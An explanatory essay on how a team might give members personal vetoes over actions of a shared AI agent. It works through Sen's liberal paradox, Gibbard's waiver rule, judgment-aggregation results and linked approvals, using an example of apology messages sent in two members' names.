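# Personal vetoes over AI agents shared by a group

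## What it means for a team member to hold a veto over a shared AI agent

A shared agent is an AI agent that takes requests from several people and acts for all of them. A member has a personal veto over an action if they can stop the agent from taking it just by refusing, whatever the other members want. A group can give each member a personal veto over actions that concern only that member, such as sending a message in their name or editing their own work, and settle everything else another way.

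Suppose a five-person team at a software company shares an AI agent in its chat channel, and the company's service goes down for an afternoon. Ana had shipped the faulty update, and Ben, who was on call, was slow to answer the alarm. Once the service is back, a colleague asks the agent to repair relations with the customer most affected. The agent drafts two messages but hasn't sent them. One accepts blame for the update in Ana's name, and the other for the delay in Ben's. Ana may want to stop hers, or she may want to send it immediately while the manager prefers to wait for the lawyers. Who may stop each message, and who may approve sending it?

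### Why an assistant built for one user has no ready answer

Companies already sell agents that raise this question. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a single instance of the company's model Claude in each channel of the workplace chat service Slack, where anyone can give it tasks or continue a conversation that someone else began.

Designers originally organised most assistants' information and authority around one primary user. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, calls this the single-user assumption. With one user, the question of who may stop a message hardly comes up, because whoever asked for the message can cancel it. Chen and colleagues use "principal" for a user whose goals, instructions, authority or resources the assistant should represent or act on. Ana and Ben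 are both principals of their team's agent. The customer, who receives what the agent writes but never operates it, is a "non-user". Only members hold personal vetoes, so the customer has none, however much the two messages affect the customer.

Developers train language models as if each had a single user. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trace this assumption through the main stages in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. The standard chat format has one slot for human input. When several people write, the software puts all their messages in that slot, each labelled with the sender's name, so Ana's name is just more text and carries no permissions. Supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example replies, then teaches the model one way of responding to the whole conversation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is further training on people's judgements of the replies,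 typically combines those judgements into a single score. None of these stages gives the model a rule for what to do when two users disagree. Yang and colleagues warn that it may instead favour assertive wording or the roles that appear most often. If Ana objects politely and a colleague insists, the model may therefore side with the colleague.

Who should have the last word on Ana's message is a decision about authority, and the team may never have made it. If so, a more capable model would follow the conversation better but still couldn't find that decision in the channel.

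### The rule and its four rivals

Under a rule of personal vetoes, Ana and Ben may each stop the message sent in their own name, but not the other's. The rule covers self-regarding acts, which are acts that concern only one member, by whichever test of "concerns" the team adopts. A member's protected sphere is the set of acts over which that member has the final say. Whether an apology to a customer belongs in anyone's protected sphere is debatable, because Ana's admission could expose the company to a claim for damages, and if she accepts part of the blame, she leaves the rest for someone else.

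The veto binds only the agent. If Ana refuses, the manager can still write to the customer under the manager's own name and describe the faulty update in full. But the manager cannot have the agent present those words as Ana's.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule similar to this one. It defines standing as authority over one particular promise, which comes from a person's relation to that promise and not from rank. If a shared agent has promised Alice to book a room, only Alice, someone she named to decide, or someone the operator's policy authorises may call it off. Being Alice's manager is not enough. A message in Ana's name is not a promise to Ana, so applying the idea to such a message takes a further argument, presumably that the customer will read the words as hers and she will have to answer for them.

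At least four other rules could settle the matter.

**The latest speaker decides.** An agent follows this rule if it treats each new instruction as an update to the task. That suits a single user, who is free to change their mind. In a team channel, if Ana writes "please hold mine" and a colleague who has not seen this then writes "go ahead with both", the agent sends the message. Wei and colleagues describe an agent that does the same with promises, dropping a promise whenever anyone cancels it and taking it up again whenever anyone reinstates it.

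**The highest rank decides.** Researchers who build and test multi-user agents have often used this rule. *Muses-Bench*, a set of tests created by Yang and colleagues, gives each simulated user an authority level from 1 to 10. In one example, a chief executive wants to halt the development of new models and announce the halt to the company, while an engineer wants to carry on and post progress updates to a personal blog. The correct response is to side with the chief executive. *Harness-MU* (2026), a design for control software around a multi-user agent, also assigns every user a fixed place in a strict hierarchy. Rank is a sensible guide for a decision such as halting a project, which affects everyone and for which someone senior must answer, but it is a much worse guide to whether Ana confesses to something. Yang and colleagues call their fixed hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation",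 and want authority in real deployments to come from explicit policy about ownership, delegation and consent.

Under majority rule, Ana's message is sent if three of the five members vote to send it. A theorem Kenneth May proved in 1952 provides a serious argument for voting. For a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that handles every possible combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds in the right direction when someone changes their vote (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*). A personal veto deliberately gives up the equal treatment of voters, because Ana's refusal to send her message counts differently from Ben's.

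**The administrator decides.** Whoever configures the agent can set limits in advance, such as letting it draft messages to customers but never send them. In Claude Tag, administrators choose which tools and data the model can reach in which channels. Such settings are predictable and easy to audit, but they cover whole classes of acts, and the person who chose them may not know about Ana or the outage. An administrator can also write personal vetoes into the settings, so the two approaches are compatible. The scheme of Wei and colleagues likewise includes operator policy as one possible source of standing. The approaches conflict only if the administrator keeps the final decision on individual messages.

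### Blocking, requiring and deciding both ways

People who say that Ana should have "the final say" over her message could mean any of three powers. Her no might be enough to block the message, her yes might be enough to make the agent send it, or she might have both powers.

| Ana's power over her message | If Ana says no | If Ana says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | It does not go out | Some other rule decides |
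| Requiring | Some other rule decides | It goes out |
| Deciding both ways | It does not go out | It goes out |

A veto is only the power to block. If Ana wants her apology to go out and the manager wants to wait for the lawyers, her veto can't get the apology sent, and the team needs another rule, perhaps one of the four rivals, to settle the dispute. A system of personal vetoes is therefore never a complete set of instructions for a shared agent, because it rules out certain acts without determining which of the remaining acts the agent performs.

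One reason to limit a veto to blocking is that a power to require actions would let Ana commit the company's agent, mail account and reputation to something others may have good grounds to oppose. When she blocks an action, the agent only leaves something undone. That often imposes less on others, but not always. Leaving a customer without a reply for three days may harm the team more than sending a clumsy apology.

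Besides treating voters unequally, a veto treats the options unequally in May's terms, because one member can block the message alone but cannot send it alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that unequal treatment of options can be justified where there is a presumption in favour of one of them, such as the presumption of innocence in a jury trial. With a shared agent, the presumption would be that nothing goes out in a member's name against that member's will. This is easier to defend for Ana's message than for, say, an edit that anyone can undo with a click, because an email is hard to take back.

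A veto also differs from a requirement of prior approval. Suppose Ana is asleep when the agent finishes the drafts. Because she has not refused, the agent may send the message in her name if she has only a veto. Under a prior approval rule, the agent must hold each message until the person named in it approves, which protects Ana better but keeps the customer waiting longer. A veto is almost useless if Ana never learns that the draft exists, so a team that wants vetoes to work has to decide whom the agent notifies and how long it waits for an answer.

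### Mill, Sen and the terms of social choice

Mill gave the idea behind the rule its classic statement in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may compel a person only to prevent harm to others, and that over the part of conduct "which merely concerns himself, his independence is, of right, absolute". He counted conduct as affecting only oneself if it did so "directly, and in the first instance", and he expected critics to point to its indirect effects on others.

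The economist Amartya Sen turned the idea into a formal condition in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He started from a common complaint against majority decision, that society should let you have pink walls if you want them, even if most of your neighbours would prefer white. His condition, minimal liberalism, is a very weak form of this demand. It requires only that at least two people can each decide at least one matter either way. Sen proved that even this can conflict with what everyone prefers. A veto gives only the power to block, so anyone who applies his result to vetoes has to check that the proof needs no more than that.

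In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) added a point that separates a personal veto from a heavily weighted vote. The force of a person's claim over their private domain lies, he said, in the personal nature of the choice, and the relative strength of different people's preferences about it does not matter. Yang and colleagues' mathematical model of a shared agent makes the contrast easy to see. In that model the agent chooses, from the acts that its policy permits, the act *a* with the highest value of

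*w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*),

where *U*₁(*a*) measures how well the act serves the first user, *w*₁ is the weight that the operator gives to that user, and so on for all *n* users. A larger weight for Ana makes her objection count for more, but if her colleagues care enough about placating the customer, their terms in the sum can still outweigh hers. A veto belongs in the policy instead. Once Ana refuses, the act of sending her message drops out of the permitted set, and no amount of enthusiasm elsewhere in the team brings it back. Yang and colleagues already place two kinds of limit in that set, one for rank and one for access to private information; a personal veto would be a third.

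Sen's own result uses three terms from social choice theory, the formal study of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision. A social state is a full description of one possible outcome for the whole group. Four states matter for Ana and Ben's team: both messages go out, only Ana's does, only Ben's does, or neither does. Ana's protected sphere covers the pairs of states that differ only in whether her message goes out. "Both" and "only Ben's" are one such pair, and "only Ana's" and "neither" are the other. In each pair, her veto lets her rule out the state in which her message goes out.

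A preference ordering is one person's ranking of all the social states, with ties allowed. It must be complete, meaning that the person can compare any two states. It must also be transitive, so if someone ranks "both" at least as high as "neither", and "neither" at least as high as "only Ana's", they also rank "both" at least as high as "only Ana's". Because Ana ranks whole states, her ordering reflects her views about Ben's message as well as her own. For example, she may mind confessing alone far more than confessing alongside him. The definition allows her to care about what happens in his protected sphere.

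The remaining term, the Pareto principle, describes how the group's ranking should depend on its members' rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes the general problem as finding procedures that use people's preferences to derive a collective ordering of the options from better to worse. The Pareto principle requires only that such a procedure rank one social state above another if every member prefers it. If all five people on the team would rather see both messages go out than neither, then "both" ranks above "neither" for the team. If even one of them disagrees, the principle doesn't determine how the team ranks that pair. A team would hardly expect that giving its members personal vetoes could mean giving up this principle.

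## Proofs that personal vetoes can conflict with what everyone prefers

A group that gives even two members the final say over one matter each cannot also guarantee that it will follow every preference all its members share. Sen proved this for every method of turning the members' rankings into a group ranking. His best-known version lets people decide a matter either way, which is more power than a veto gives, but the theorem also holds for one-way powers such as Ana's and Ben's.

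### Sen's theorem and its proof

Sen asked very little of the group's ranking. It may contain ties, and it need not be transitive. It only has to be free of cycles, in which the group ranks one state above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. A group with such a cycle has no best choice among the three, because whichever state it picks, it ranks another one higher. Sen proved that no method can always avoid cycles while meeting these conditions:

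1. The method gives an answer whatever rankings the members have (social choice theorists call this "unrestricted domain").
2. It follows any preference that all the members share (the Pareto principle).
3. It lets at least two members each decide at least one pair of states both ways (minimal liberalism).

Sen's own example has two people, whom most writers call Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that several countries once banned as obscene. The book can go to Prude, to Lewd or to nobody. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

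Suppose each man can decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so the group ranks "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads". Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so the group ranks "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", because Prude wants to protect Lewd and Lewd wants to torment Prude. By the Pareto principle, the group must rank "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads", so its ranking is circular.

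This example rules out any method that gives the two men those particular rights. To cover every method, Sen had to show that the conflict arises whichever pairs the two people control. The example covers pairs with one state in common, in this case "nobody reads". If both people control the same pair, a conflict arises when they disagree about it. The remaining case is two pairs with no state in common. Suppose the first person decides between *x* and *y* and ranks the four states *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*, from best to worst. The second decides between *z* and *w* and ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. The first person's right puts *x* above *y*, and the second person's puts *z* above *w*. Both people prefer *y* to *z* and *w* to *x*. If all the other members share those two preferences, the group ranks *x* above *y*, *y* above *z*, *z* above *w*, and *w* above *x*.

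The first condition requires a method to handle every combination of rankings, so it fails if there is just one it can't handle. A group could use such a method for years without that combination coming up.

### Why one-way vetoes are enough

In Sen's example, Lewd wants to read the book, so he uses a power to require that outcome rather than a veto. If each man could only refuse to read, Lewd would have no reason to use his veto. The group could then rank "nobody reads" first, "Prude reads" second and "Lewd reads" last without a cycle.

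Salles and Zhang (2009), in *Rights Revisited, and Limited*, find a different fault in the example, which leaves unclear whether Lewd could still read the book if Prude did. They therefore allow four states, including one in which both men read it, and get two cycles instead of Sen's one. But both cycles still depend on Lewd's power to require, so their version does not settle the matter for vetoes either.

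Sen's one-way version gives each of two people power over one pair of states, in one direction only. If the person prefers the first state to the second, the group must rank the first higher. If the person prefers the second, the group may rank the two however it likes. The two powers must favour different states and count against different states. Ana's veto contains such a power, because she can put "only Ben's" above "both" by refusing to let her message join his. Ben's veto does too, because he can put "neither" above "only Ben's".

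Suppose Ana and Ben rank the four possible outcomes of the outage as follows.

| Rank | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (best) | Only Ben's message goes out | Only Ana's message goes out |
| 3 | Both go out | Both go out |
| 2 | Neither goes out | Neither goes out |
| 1 (worst) | Only Ana's message goes out | Only Ben's message goes out |

Each would most like the other to take the blame alone. But both fear losing the customer, so they would rather both confess than leave the customer without an answer. Suppose the other three team members also prefer sending both messages to sending neither. Their remaining preferences make no difference.

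Everyone prefers both messages to none, so the Pareto principle ranks "both" above "neither". Ben would rather send nothing than confess alone, so his veto ranks "neither" above "only Ben's". Ana would rather let Ben confess alone than join him, so her veto ranks "only Ben's" above "both". These three rankings form a cycle, even though neither Ana nor Ben has required the agent to do anything. Swapping their names gives a second cycle, with "only Ana's" in place of "only Ben's".

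The conflict remains even if the agent only has to choose an action, not rank the options, provided the conditions apply directly to its choices. In Salles and Zhang's version, the agent must not choose a state if everyone prefers another available one, or if a person with power over that pair of states does. Ana's veto then excludes "both" and "only Ana's". Ben's veto excludes "only Ben's". The Pareto principle excludes "neither", and nothing remains. An agent that respects the vetoes will send nothing, even though all five members would rather it sent both messages. To follow their shared preference, it would have to send at least one message despite a refusal.

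Ana and Ben might avoid this by each agreeing to give up their veto if the other does. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed a rule for waiving rights in 1974, and *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* (Karni, 1976) describes it as consistent with the Pareto principle.

The conflict also depends on the agent being able to send both messages. Suppose the company will send the customer at most one apology, so "both" is no longer an option. Ana's veto can then only rank "neither" above "only Ana's", and Ben's can only rank "neither" above "only Ben's". Sen's one-way version excludes this case, where both vetoes support "neither". No cycle can form, because that would require everyone to prefer some message to "neither", and the person named in that message has refused it. A team therefore has more reason to expect this conflict when the agent combines several members' acts,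 as in a joint apology or a set of linked edits, than when it does one thing for one person.

Salles and Zhang discuss a weaker veto, in which a person's preference stops the group from ranking the pair the opposite way but allows a tie. Ana's refusal would then prevent the team from ranking "both" above "only Ben's", but the team could treat them as equally good. The cycle disappears if the group ranks one state above another only when everyone agrees and treats all other pairs as ties. But this weaker veto is little use to Ana, since the agent may break the tie by sending her message.

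Salles and Zhang also try a version for choices. The group names a set of acceptable states. If a person's preference counts against a state, the set may include that state only if it also includes the one they prefer. In the apologies example, this again leaves no acceptable state. "Neither" is ruled out because everyone prefers "both". The two states with a single message could be acceptable only alongside "neither", so they are ruled out as well. "Both" could be acceptable only alongside "only Ben's", so it is also ruled out.

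### Cycles that don't need the Pareto principle

A team could drop the Pareto principle and accept that its agent will sometimes do one thing when every member prefers another. That may not be enough if members have two-way powers, which let them decide an issue either way. Gibbard showed in 1974 that such powers can form a cycle even without the Pareto principle, and Salles and Zhang also note this possibility.

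Suppose both apologies are going out, and each can be formal or friendly. Ana and Ben each decide the tone of their own message, whatever tone the other uses. Ana wants her tone to match Ben's, so that the team looks united. Ben wants his to differ from Ana's, so that the customer doesn't suspect a template. The team's ranking then goes round like this:

- When Ben's message is formal, Ana wants hers formal too. "Both formal" ranks above "Ana friendly, Ben formal".
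- When Ana's is friendly, Ben wants his formal. "Ana friendly, Ben formal" ranks above "both friendly".
- When Ben's is friendly, Ana wants hers friendly. "Both friendly" ranks above "Ana formal, Ben friendly".
- When Ana's is formal, Ben wants his friendly. "Ana formal, Ben friendly" ranks above "both formal".

No step relies on a preference that everyone shares, but Ana and Ben need more power here than minimal liberalism gives them. Each controls two pairs of states, and Ana uses her power once for a formal message and once for a friendly one.

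One-way vetoes alone cannot produce such a cycle. When Ana vetoes her message, the group ranks a state without it above an otherwise identical state with it. Each step down a chain of vetoes therefore adds one act, so the chain can never return to its starting point. This holds for any number of members and acts. The apology cycle returns to its start through the Pareto step, which ranks two messages above none.

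If a team uses only vetoes and is willing to give up the Pareto principle, it therefore always has at least one option that no veto blocks, because the agent can do none of the disputed acts. If members can also require acts, there may be no option that respects every veto and requirement. This is a better argument for limiting members to vetoes than the general idea that blocking an act imposes less on others than requiring one.

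The argument assumes that the agent has the option of doing nothing. If it must send Ana's message today, in either a formal or a friendly tone, and she may veto either one, she can choose the tone by vetoing the other. If Ben has the same pair of vetoes, the tone cycle can return. A team that sets a deadline for the agent to act may therefore turn vetoes into powers to decide either way without noticing.

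### When a shared report contradicts itself

Shared agents also write documents for the whole team, such as a weekly status report. Each member may have the final say over the report's statements about their own work. Dietrich and List (2004) prove a result for such cases, where a group must accept or reject related statements, in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*.

Say Ana is responsible for a software module and Ben for its manual. Ana has the final say on "the module is ready", and Ben on "the manual is final". The team members have agreed that if the module is ready, the manual is final, because they never call a module ready before its documentation is done. Ana thinks the module is ready and the manual is final, while Ben thinks neither is true. The other three members accept the agreed rule.

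| Statement | Ana | Ben | Report | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The module is ready | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Ana has the final say |
| If the module is ready, the manual is final | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Everyone agrees |
| The manual is final | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Ben has the final say |

Ana's and Ben's views are each consistent, but the agent that combines them must report that the module is ready, that a ready module has a final manual, and that the manual isn't final. Dietrich and List use the same pattern for Lewd and Prude, with a copy of the book for each man. They also describe a committee in which half the members are experts on whether carbon emissions exceed a threshold, and the other half on whether exceeding it would cause global warming. The experts' two answers together imply that there will be warming, which every member rejects.

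Their theorem covers any list of statements in which every two are connected. Two statements are connected if we can affirm or deny each one so that some other statements on the list are compatible with either choice alone but not with both together. In the status report, the agreed rule is compatible with "the module is ready" and with "the manual is not final", but not with both together.

For the proof, suppose Ana holds the first of the two views, Ben holds the second, and everyone accepts the linking statements. Ana's and Ben's views both go into the report because each has the final say on that view. The linking statements go in because everyone accepts them, so the report contradicts itself. Dietrich and List derive Sen's theorem as a special case by treating "*x* is better than *y*" as one more statement that a group may accept or reject. They also prove a version for two separate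 subgroups, each of which has the final say only when its own members agree. Giving the module to a pair of developers and the manual to a pair of writers would therefore not remove the problem.

The effect of vetoes depends largely on whether the report may leave a question open. Dietrich and List find that vetoes over a statement and its denial are enough for the paradox if the report must include one or the other for every statement. The reason is the same as with the two tones: if Ana can veto both "ready" and "not ready", and the report must include one of them, she decides which. If the report may leave questions open, vetoes don't cause the paradox, because the agent can include only the statements that every member accepts. This satisfies every veto and keeps every unanimous judgement. It also can't produce a contradiction, because all the statements come from one member's consistent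 set of judgements. But the resulting report contains little. In this case, it would include the agreed rule but no information about whether anything is finished.

The agent can decline to state whether the module is ready, but it must either send Ana's apology or not send it. While it waits, the team is in the state "neither", which everyone likes less than "both".

Dietrich and List show that the contradiction also disappears if just one member defers to the others, adopting their judgements on matters where they have the final say. If Ana accepts Ben's word that the manual isn't final, she must either withdraw her claim that the module is ready or stop accepting the agreed rule. Either way, the report is consistent. Such deference seems reasonable to hope for in a status report, since Ben presumably knows more about his manual than Ana does. It is harder to expect over an apology, where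 Ana may know exactly what Ben wants and still want something else.

A team can also try to limit final says to matters with no logical link to one another. Dietrich and List prove that this works, but they expect such arrangements to be rare because almost all realistic group decisions involve some interaction between people, though they offer no data on this. Many entries in a team's report are probably separate, such as one person's holiday dates and another's travel budget. But the entries most likely to matter to a customer, such as whether a product is ready to ship, tend to depend on several people's work.

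Dietrich and List add that when the statements are factual, the choice between expert rights and unanimity depends partly on which is more likely to produce correct judgements. This likelihood depends on how competent the experts and the others are, and on whether they reached their judgements independently. A team might reasonably trust Ben over four colleagues about the manual, but not let him decide alone whether the whole release is ready.

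### Sen's theorem in AI research

Abhilash Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Mishra adapts Sen's example of Lewd and Prude to two human raters and three possible outputs about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and that the question is complicated. Mishra suggests that someone who puts individual rights first would let a single rater's preference decide between some of these outputs, and then uses Sen's argument to reach the same impossibility result.

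The adaptation justifies a personal right less well than Sen's example does. Whether Lewd reads a novel is plausibly his own business, but what a model tells all its users about a political party is hardly the private business of one rater. A developer could therefore deny the rater any such right and avoid the conflict. Mishra also calls Sen's theorem stronger than Arrow's, the best-known impossibility result in social choice, because it doesn't need two of Arrow's assumptions, that the group's ranking is transitive and that its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. But Sen assumes personal rights, which is a much stronger assumption than Arrow's condition that no one person dictates every outcome.

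Later alignment research has used social choice mainly to combine many people's preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) presents the field as a source of methods for handling disagreement among the people who give feedback, and cites Mishra for applying Arrow's theorem. A successor, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), is about finding the model that does most for social welfare. Its main theorem turns that task, under certain assumptions, into a standard type of optimisation problem. A welfare total, like a weighted sum of preferences, gives nobody a veto.

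None of these three papers applies Sen's theorem to an agent that a team shares. Sen wrote about societies, and Dietrich and List wrote about committees and similar groups, so the examples of the apologies and the status report extend their results to a new setting. The mathematics still applies, because it depends only on how people rank the outcomes and who has power over which pairs. However, someone could dispute the assumption that only Ana has the right to stop an apology in her name.

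### How often such preferences occur

The proofs show that vetoes and the Pareto principle are incompatible under certain combinations of preferences. They don't measure how often teams have those preferences.

A rough count suggests that few combinations of rankings let one-way vetoes produce a cycle. Four states can be ranked in 24 ways without ties, so Ana's and Ben's rankings can combine in 576 ways. A cycle requires one of them to rank "only the other's message" above "both", and "both" above "neither". The other must rank "both" above "neither", and "neither" above sending their own message alone. Sixteen combinations fit with Ana in the first role and sixteen with Ben in it. The mirrored rankings in the table above are counted in both groups, so there are 31 distinct combinations, or about 5% of the total. In a team of five, the other three members must also prefer both messages to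 neither. If each is as likely as not to do so, independently, the share falls below 1%.

Real preferences are not random, so these percentages are not estimates for real teams. The required preferences may be much more common where people share blame, since many would like a colleague to own up first but would own up together rather than lose a customer. They may be very rare where the agent tidies each member's own notes and nobody cares what happens to anyone else's.

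In the table, Ana wants her own message held back whether or not Ben's goes out, but she would accept having it sent if that were necessary to get his sent too. Writers on Sen's theorem call this a meddlesome preference, because she cares more about what happens in Ben's protected sphere than in her own. People can have such preferences for ordinary practical reasons, not only out of nosiness. Salles and Zhang imagine an employer who wants her servant to shower in the morning because a bath would leave the servant sleepy all day. The servant wants the employer to sleep on her side because the employer is bad-tempered after a night on her back. Each cares about the other's private habits because she has to work with the results, as members of a team often do. To learn how common such preferences are, researchers would have to ask people in real teams to rank whole outcomes, including what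 the agent does for their colleagues.

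## Waiving, trading and limiting vetoes

If Ana and Ben both use their vetoes, the agent sends nothing, although all five members would rather it sent both apologies. Several replies to Sen are meant to avoid this result while still treating a right as a claim on how the group ranks outcomes. People could waive or trade their rights, or the group could ignore some of their preferences or grant narrower rights. Each reply gives a shared agent a different rule, and the rules differ on which apologies it should send.

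### Waiving a veto that would backfire

Gibbard proposed that people give up a right whenever using it would not benefit them. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, states the rule formally. A person who prefers state *x* to state *y*, and has the right to put *x* above *y*, waives that right if a chain of one or more moves from *x* can end in a state, other than *y*, that the person likes no better than *y*. The group has to move from one state to another when someone else has a right to put the second above the first, or when everyone prefers the second.

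The first of Ana's two vetoes puts "only Ben's" above "both". If she uses it, Ben can reply with his own veto, which puts "neither" above "only Ben's". Ana likes "neither" less than "both", so she waives her first veto.

Her second veto puts "neither" above "only Ana's". Everyone prefers "both" to "neither", and Ben's veto puts "only Ana's" above "both", so this chain leads back to "only Ana's". Gibbard's rule doesn't count such a return because, as Suzumura explains, someone back at the starting point still has the right to leave it. No other chain leaves Ana as badly off as confessing alone, so she keeps this veto.

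Ben is in the same position with the roles reversed, so each of them gives up the veto against joining the other and keeps the veto against being the only one to confess. The remaining vetoes rule out sending just one message, and the shared preference rules out sending neither, so the agent sends both. Gibbard proved that, however the members of a group rank the states, his rule always leaves at least one to choose and never chooses a state when everyone prefers another available one.

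The waiver doesn't depend on the other three colleagues. If one of them would rather send nothing, Ana's first veto still backfires, because Ben's veto alone is enough to cause that. The options "both" and "neither" then survive, and the team needs another rule to choose between them.

Sen objected that when rights conflict with unanimous preferences, Gibbard's rule always sacrifices the rights. Chang (2000) replies in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that the rule does so only when the holder of the right cares more about something else. On this view, the agent gives up Ana's silence because she herself judges that keeping the customer matters more, not for Ben's sake.

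That reply is less convincing in one of Gibbard's own examples. Two people each choose a colour for their bedroom walls. One likes white and the other yellow, but each cares more about the other's walls than about their own. Under the waiver, the person who likes white gets yellow walls and the person who likes yellow gets white ones, which Suzumura finds "rather hard to swallow". Ana's and Ben's rankings have exactly the same pattern, so an agent that knows only the rankings can't tell the two cases apart. Yet sending both apologies seems sensible, because Ana and Ben could lose a customer, while neither person in Gibbard's example has any obvious stake in the other's bedroom.

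A more serious objection for a shared agent is that Ana hasn't agreed to give up her veto. The agent has worked out that she would do better without it, and has acted as though she had agreed. To do this reliably, it must know how she ranks all four outcomes and whether Ben would really refuse to confess alone. If it is wrong about Ben, keeping her veto would have got her the outcome she likes best, and the agent has published her confession unnecessarily. Suzumura notes that Gibbard's system requires a lot of information even in theory. The amount grows quickly with the number of messages. For example, five messages that the agent can each send or hold back give 32 possible outcomes.

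If Ana has just refused, her refusal is also evidence about what she wants, and probably better evidence than a ranking the agent pieced together from the channel. This weakens the defence that the agent only does what a well-informed Ana would do for herself. Rather than send the message anyway because of its calculation, the agent should go back to her and explain that Ben won't confess alone, so her refusal will leave the customer with no apology.

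A small change can also break the rule. The economist Jerry Kelly suggested that people should waive a right only if using it could leave them strictly worse off, since someone who ends up equally well off has lost nothing. Suzumura proved that no method with this change works for every combination of rankings. In the proof, two people can each decide either way, and one wants their choices to match while the other wants the choices to differ, as in the dispute over formal and friendly apologies. With two messages and one veto each, Kelly's change makes no difference, because Ana strictly prefers "both" to "neither".

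### Offering both or neither

Gibbard defended his waiver by appealing to a tradition of free contract, which lets people trade their rights for something they value more. That suggests letting Ana and Ben make the bargain themselves. Peter Bernholz, whom Chang cites, had argued in 1974 that nobody would apply a liberal rule in all circumstances. Harel and Nitzan based a solution on exchange in *The Libertarian resolution of the Paretian liberal paradox* (1987). Their central concept is a "non-exchangeable rights system", presumably one that leaves people with no worthwhile swaps to make. Gekker (1991), in *On the impossibility of an envy-free Paretian liberal*, compares this concept with theories of fairness and finds that some definitions of a fair assignment of rights lead to new impossibility results.

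For a shared agent, the simplest trade is a linked approval. The agent asks Ana and Ben whether it may send both their messages, and it sends neither until both agree. Ana prefers sending both to sending neither, so she has no reason to refuse. If Ben refuses, her answer changes nothing, and if he agrees, her approval gets both messages sent. The same is true of Ben, so both approve and both messages go out.

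Suzumura reaches a similar result by letting each person choose a policy that depends on what the other does, such as "I'll confess if you do". If their rankings follow the same pattern as Ana's and Ben's, and each can predict the other's response, two outcomes are stable, corresponding to "both" and "neither". Everyone prefers "both". Neither person has to know the other's ranking to work this out, which is a large advantage over the waiver. No outcome is stable under this method when one person wants to match and the other wants to differ. Linked approvals wouldn't settle the dispute over tone either, because whatever tone pleases Ana displeases Ben.

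Sen doubted that people would keep such contracts. If Lewd gave up the book on condition that Prude read it, he would need a way to make sure that Prude did. According to Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), if Lewd picked up a copy a week later, enforcing the contract would require the state to order him to pay Prude a penalty, and to imprison him if he refused.

An agent that holds both messages largely removes this problem for a single act, because neither Ana nor Ben has to go first and trust the other to follow. The agent could put both apologies in one email, so that one can't bounce while the other arrives. But the agent can't stop Ana from writing to the customer privately the next day to say that the outage was really Ben's fault.

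Continuing bargains are harder for an agent to handle. Suppose Ana agrees to leave Ben's changes in a shared document as long as he leaves hers, and a week later she asks the agent to undo his. The agent must either let her break the bargain or refuse her new instruction because of her earlier one. If it refuses, it becomes the enforcer that the Lewd and Prude contract needed. Linked approvals therefore work best for acts that happen at a single moment.

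Sen also questioned whether people would make the bargain at all. Lewd or Prude might want the outcome and still refuse to trade, because they believe in minding their own business. Chang answers that someone who refuses on principle doesn't prefer the trade, all things considered, so the group has ignored no unanimous preference. Sen argued that the conflict remains, because what people desire, or what would make them happier, can differ from what they choose. A team's agent doesn't need to settle this dispute. If Ana says no, it sends nothing, whether she refuses on principle or out of embarrassment. Sen accepted in 1992 that people should generally be free to trade rights of this kind.

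Linking approvals does change the consequences of refusing. With separate vetoes, Ana's refusal stops only her own message, but when approvals are linked it stops Ben's too, and her colleagues may blame her when the customer leaves. Kaushik Basu's *Coercion contract and the limits of the market* (2007) points out that the principle of free contract depends on a way to tell voluntary choices from coerced ones, and that economists have said little about this. The paper looks for rules on when to override a contract without abandoning the Pareto framework. Ana's approval would be weaker evidence of a voluntary choice if her manager had proposed the deal and was watching for her answer.

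An agent can reduce this pressure by collecting the answers privately and reporting only that it doesn't have the approvals it needs. That hides Ana's refusal from the rest of the team, but Ben knows he said yes and can work out that she refused. With three or more people in the bundle, nobody else can be sure who refused, though each extra person also makes a refusal more likely. If each of five people has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the whole bundle goes through only 59% of the time. A team could also let only the people named in the messages propose a link, so that a manager can't tie Ana's consent to something her colleagues badly want.

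### Ignoring preferences about other people's business

Ana and Ben's difficulty arises because both have meddlesome preferences. Suzumura tests for these with an example from the theorist Julian Blau, in which two people control separate pairs of states. The test compares the strength of a person's preferences using only the order in which they rank the states. One preference counts as stronger than another if its two states are further apart in the ranking and the weaker pair falls within the range they span.

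Ana is a meddler by this test. She ranks "only Ben's" one place above "both", which differs from it only in her own message, but two places above "neither", which differs from it only in Ben's message. Ben prefers "neither" to "only Ben's". He meddles in the same way. With one message and one veto each, the cycle requires both to be meddlers, so it disappears if either stops meddling.

An agent could therefore disregard what members want for each other's messages. Ana and Ben each prefer "both" to "neither" only because of what the other's message would do, so this shared preference would no longer count. Both vetoes would stand, and the agent would send nothing. This would protect Ana and Ben from meddling that neither of them minds very much, but the team would lose its customer.

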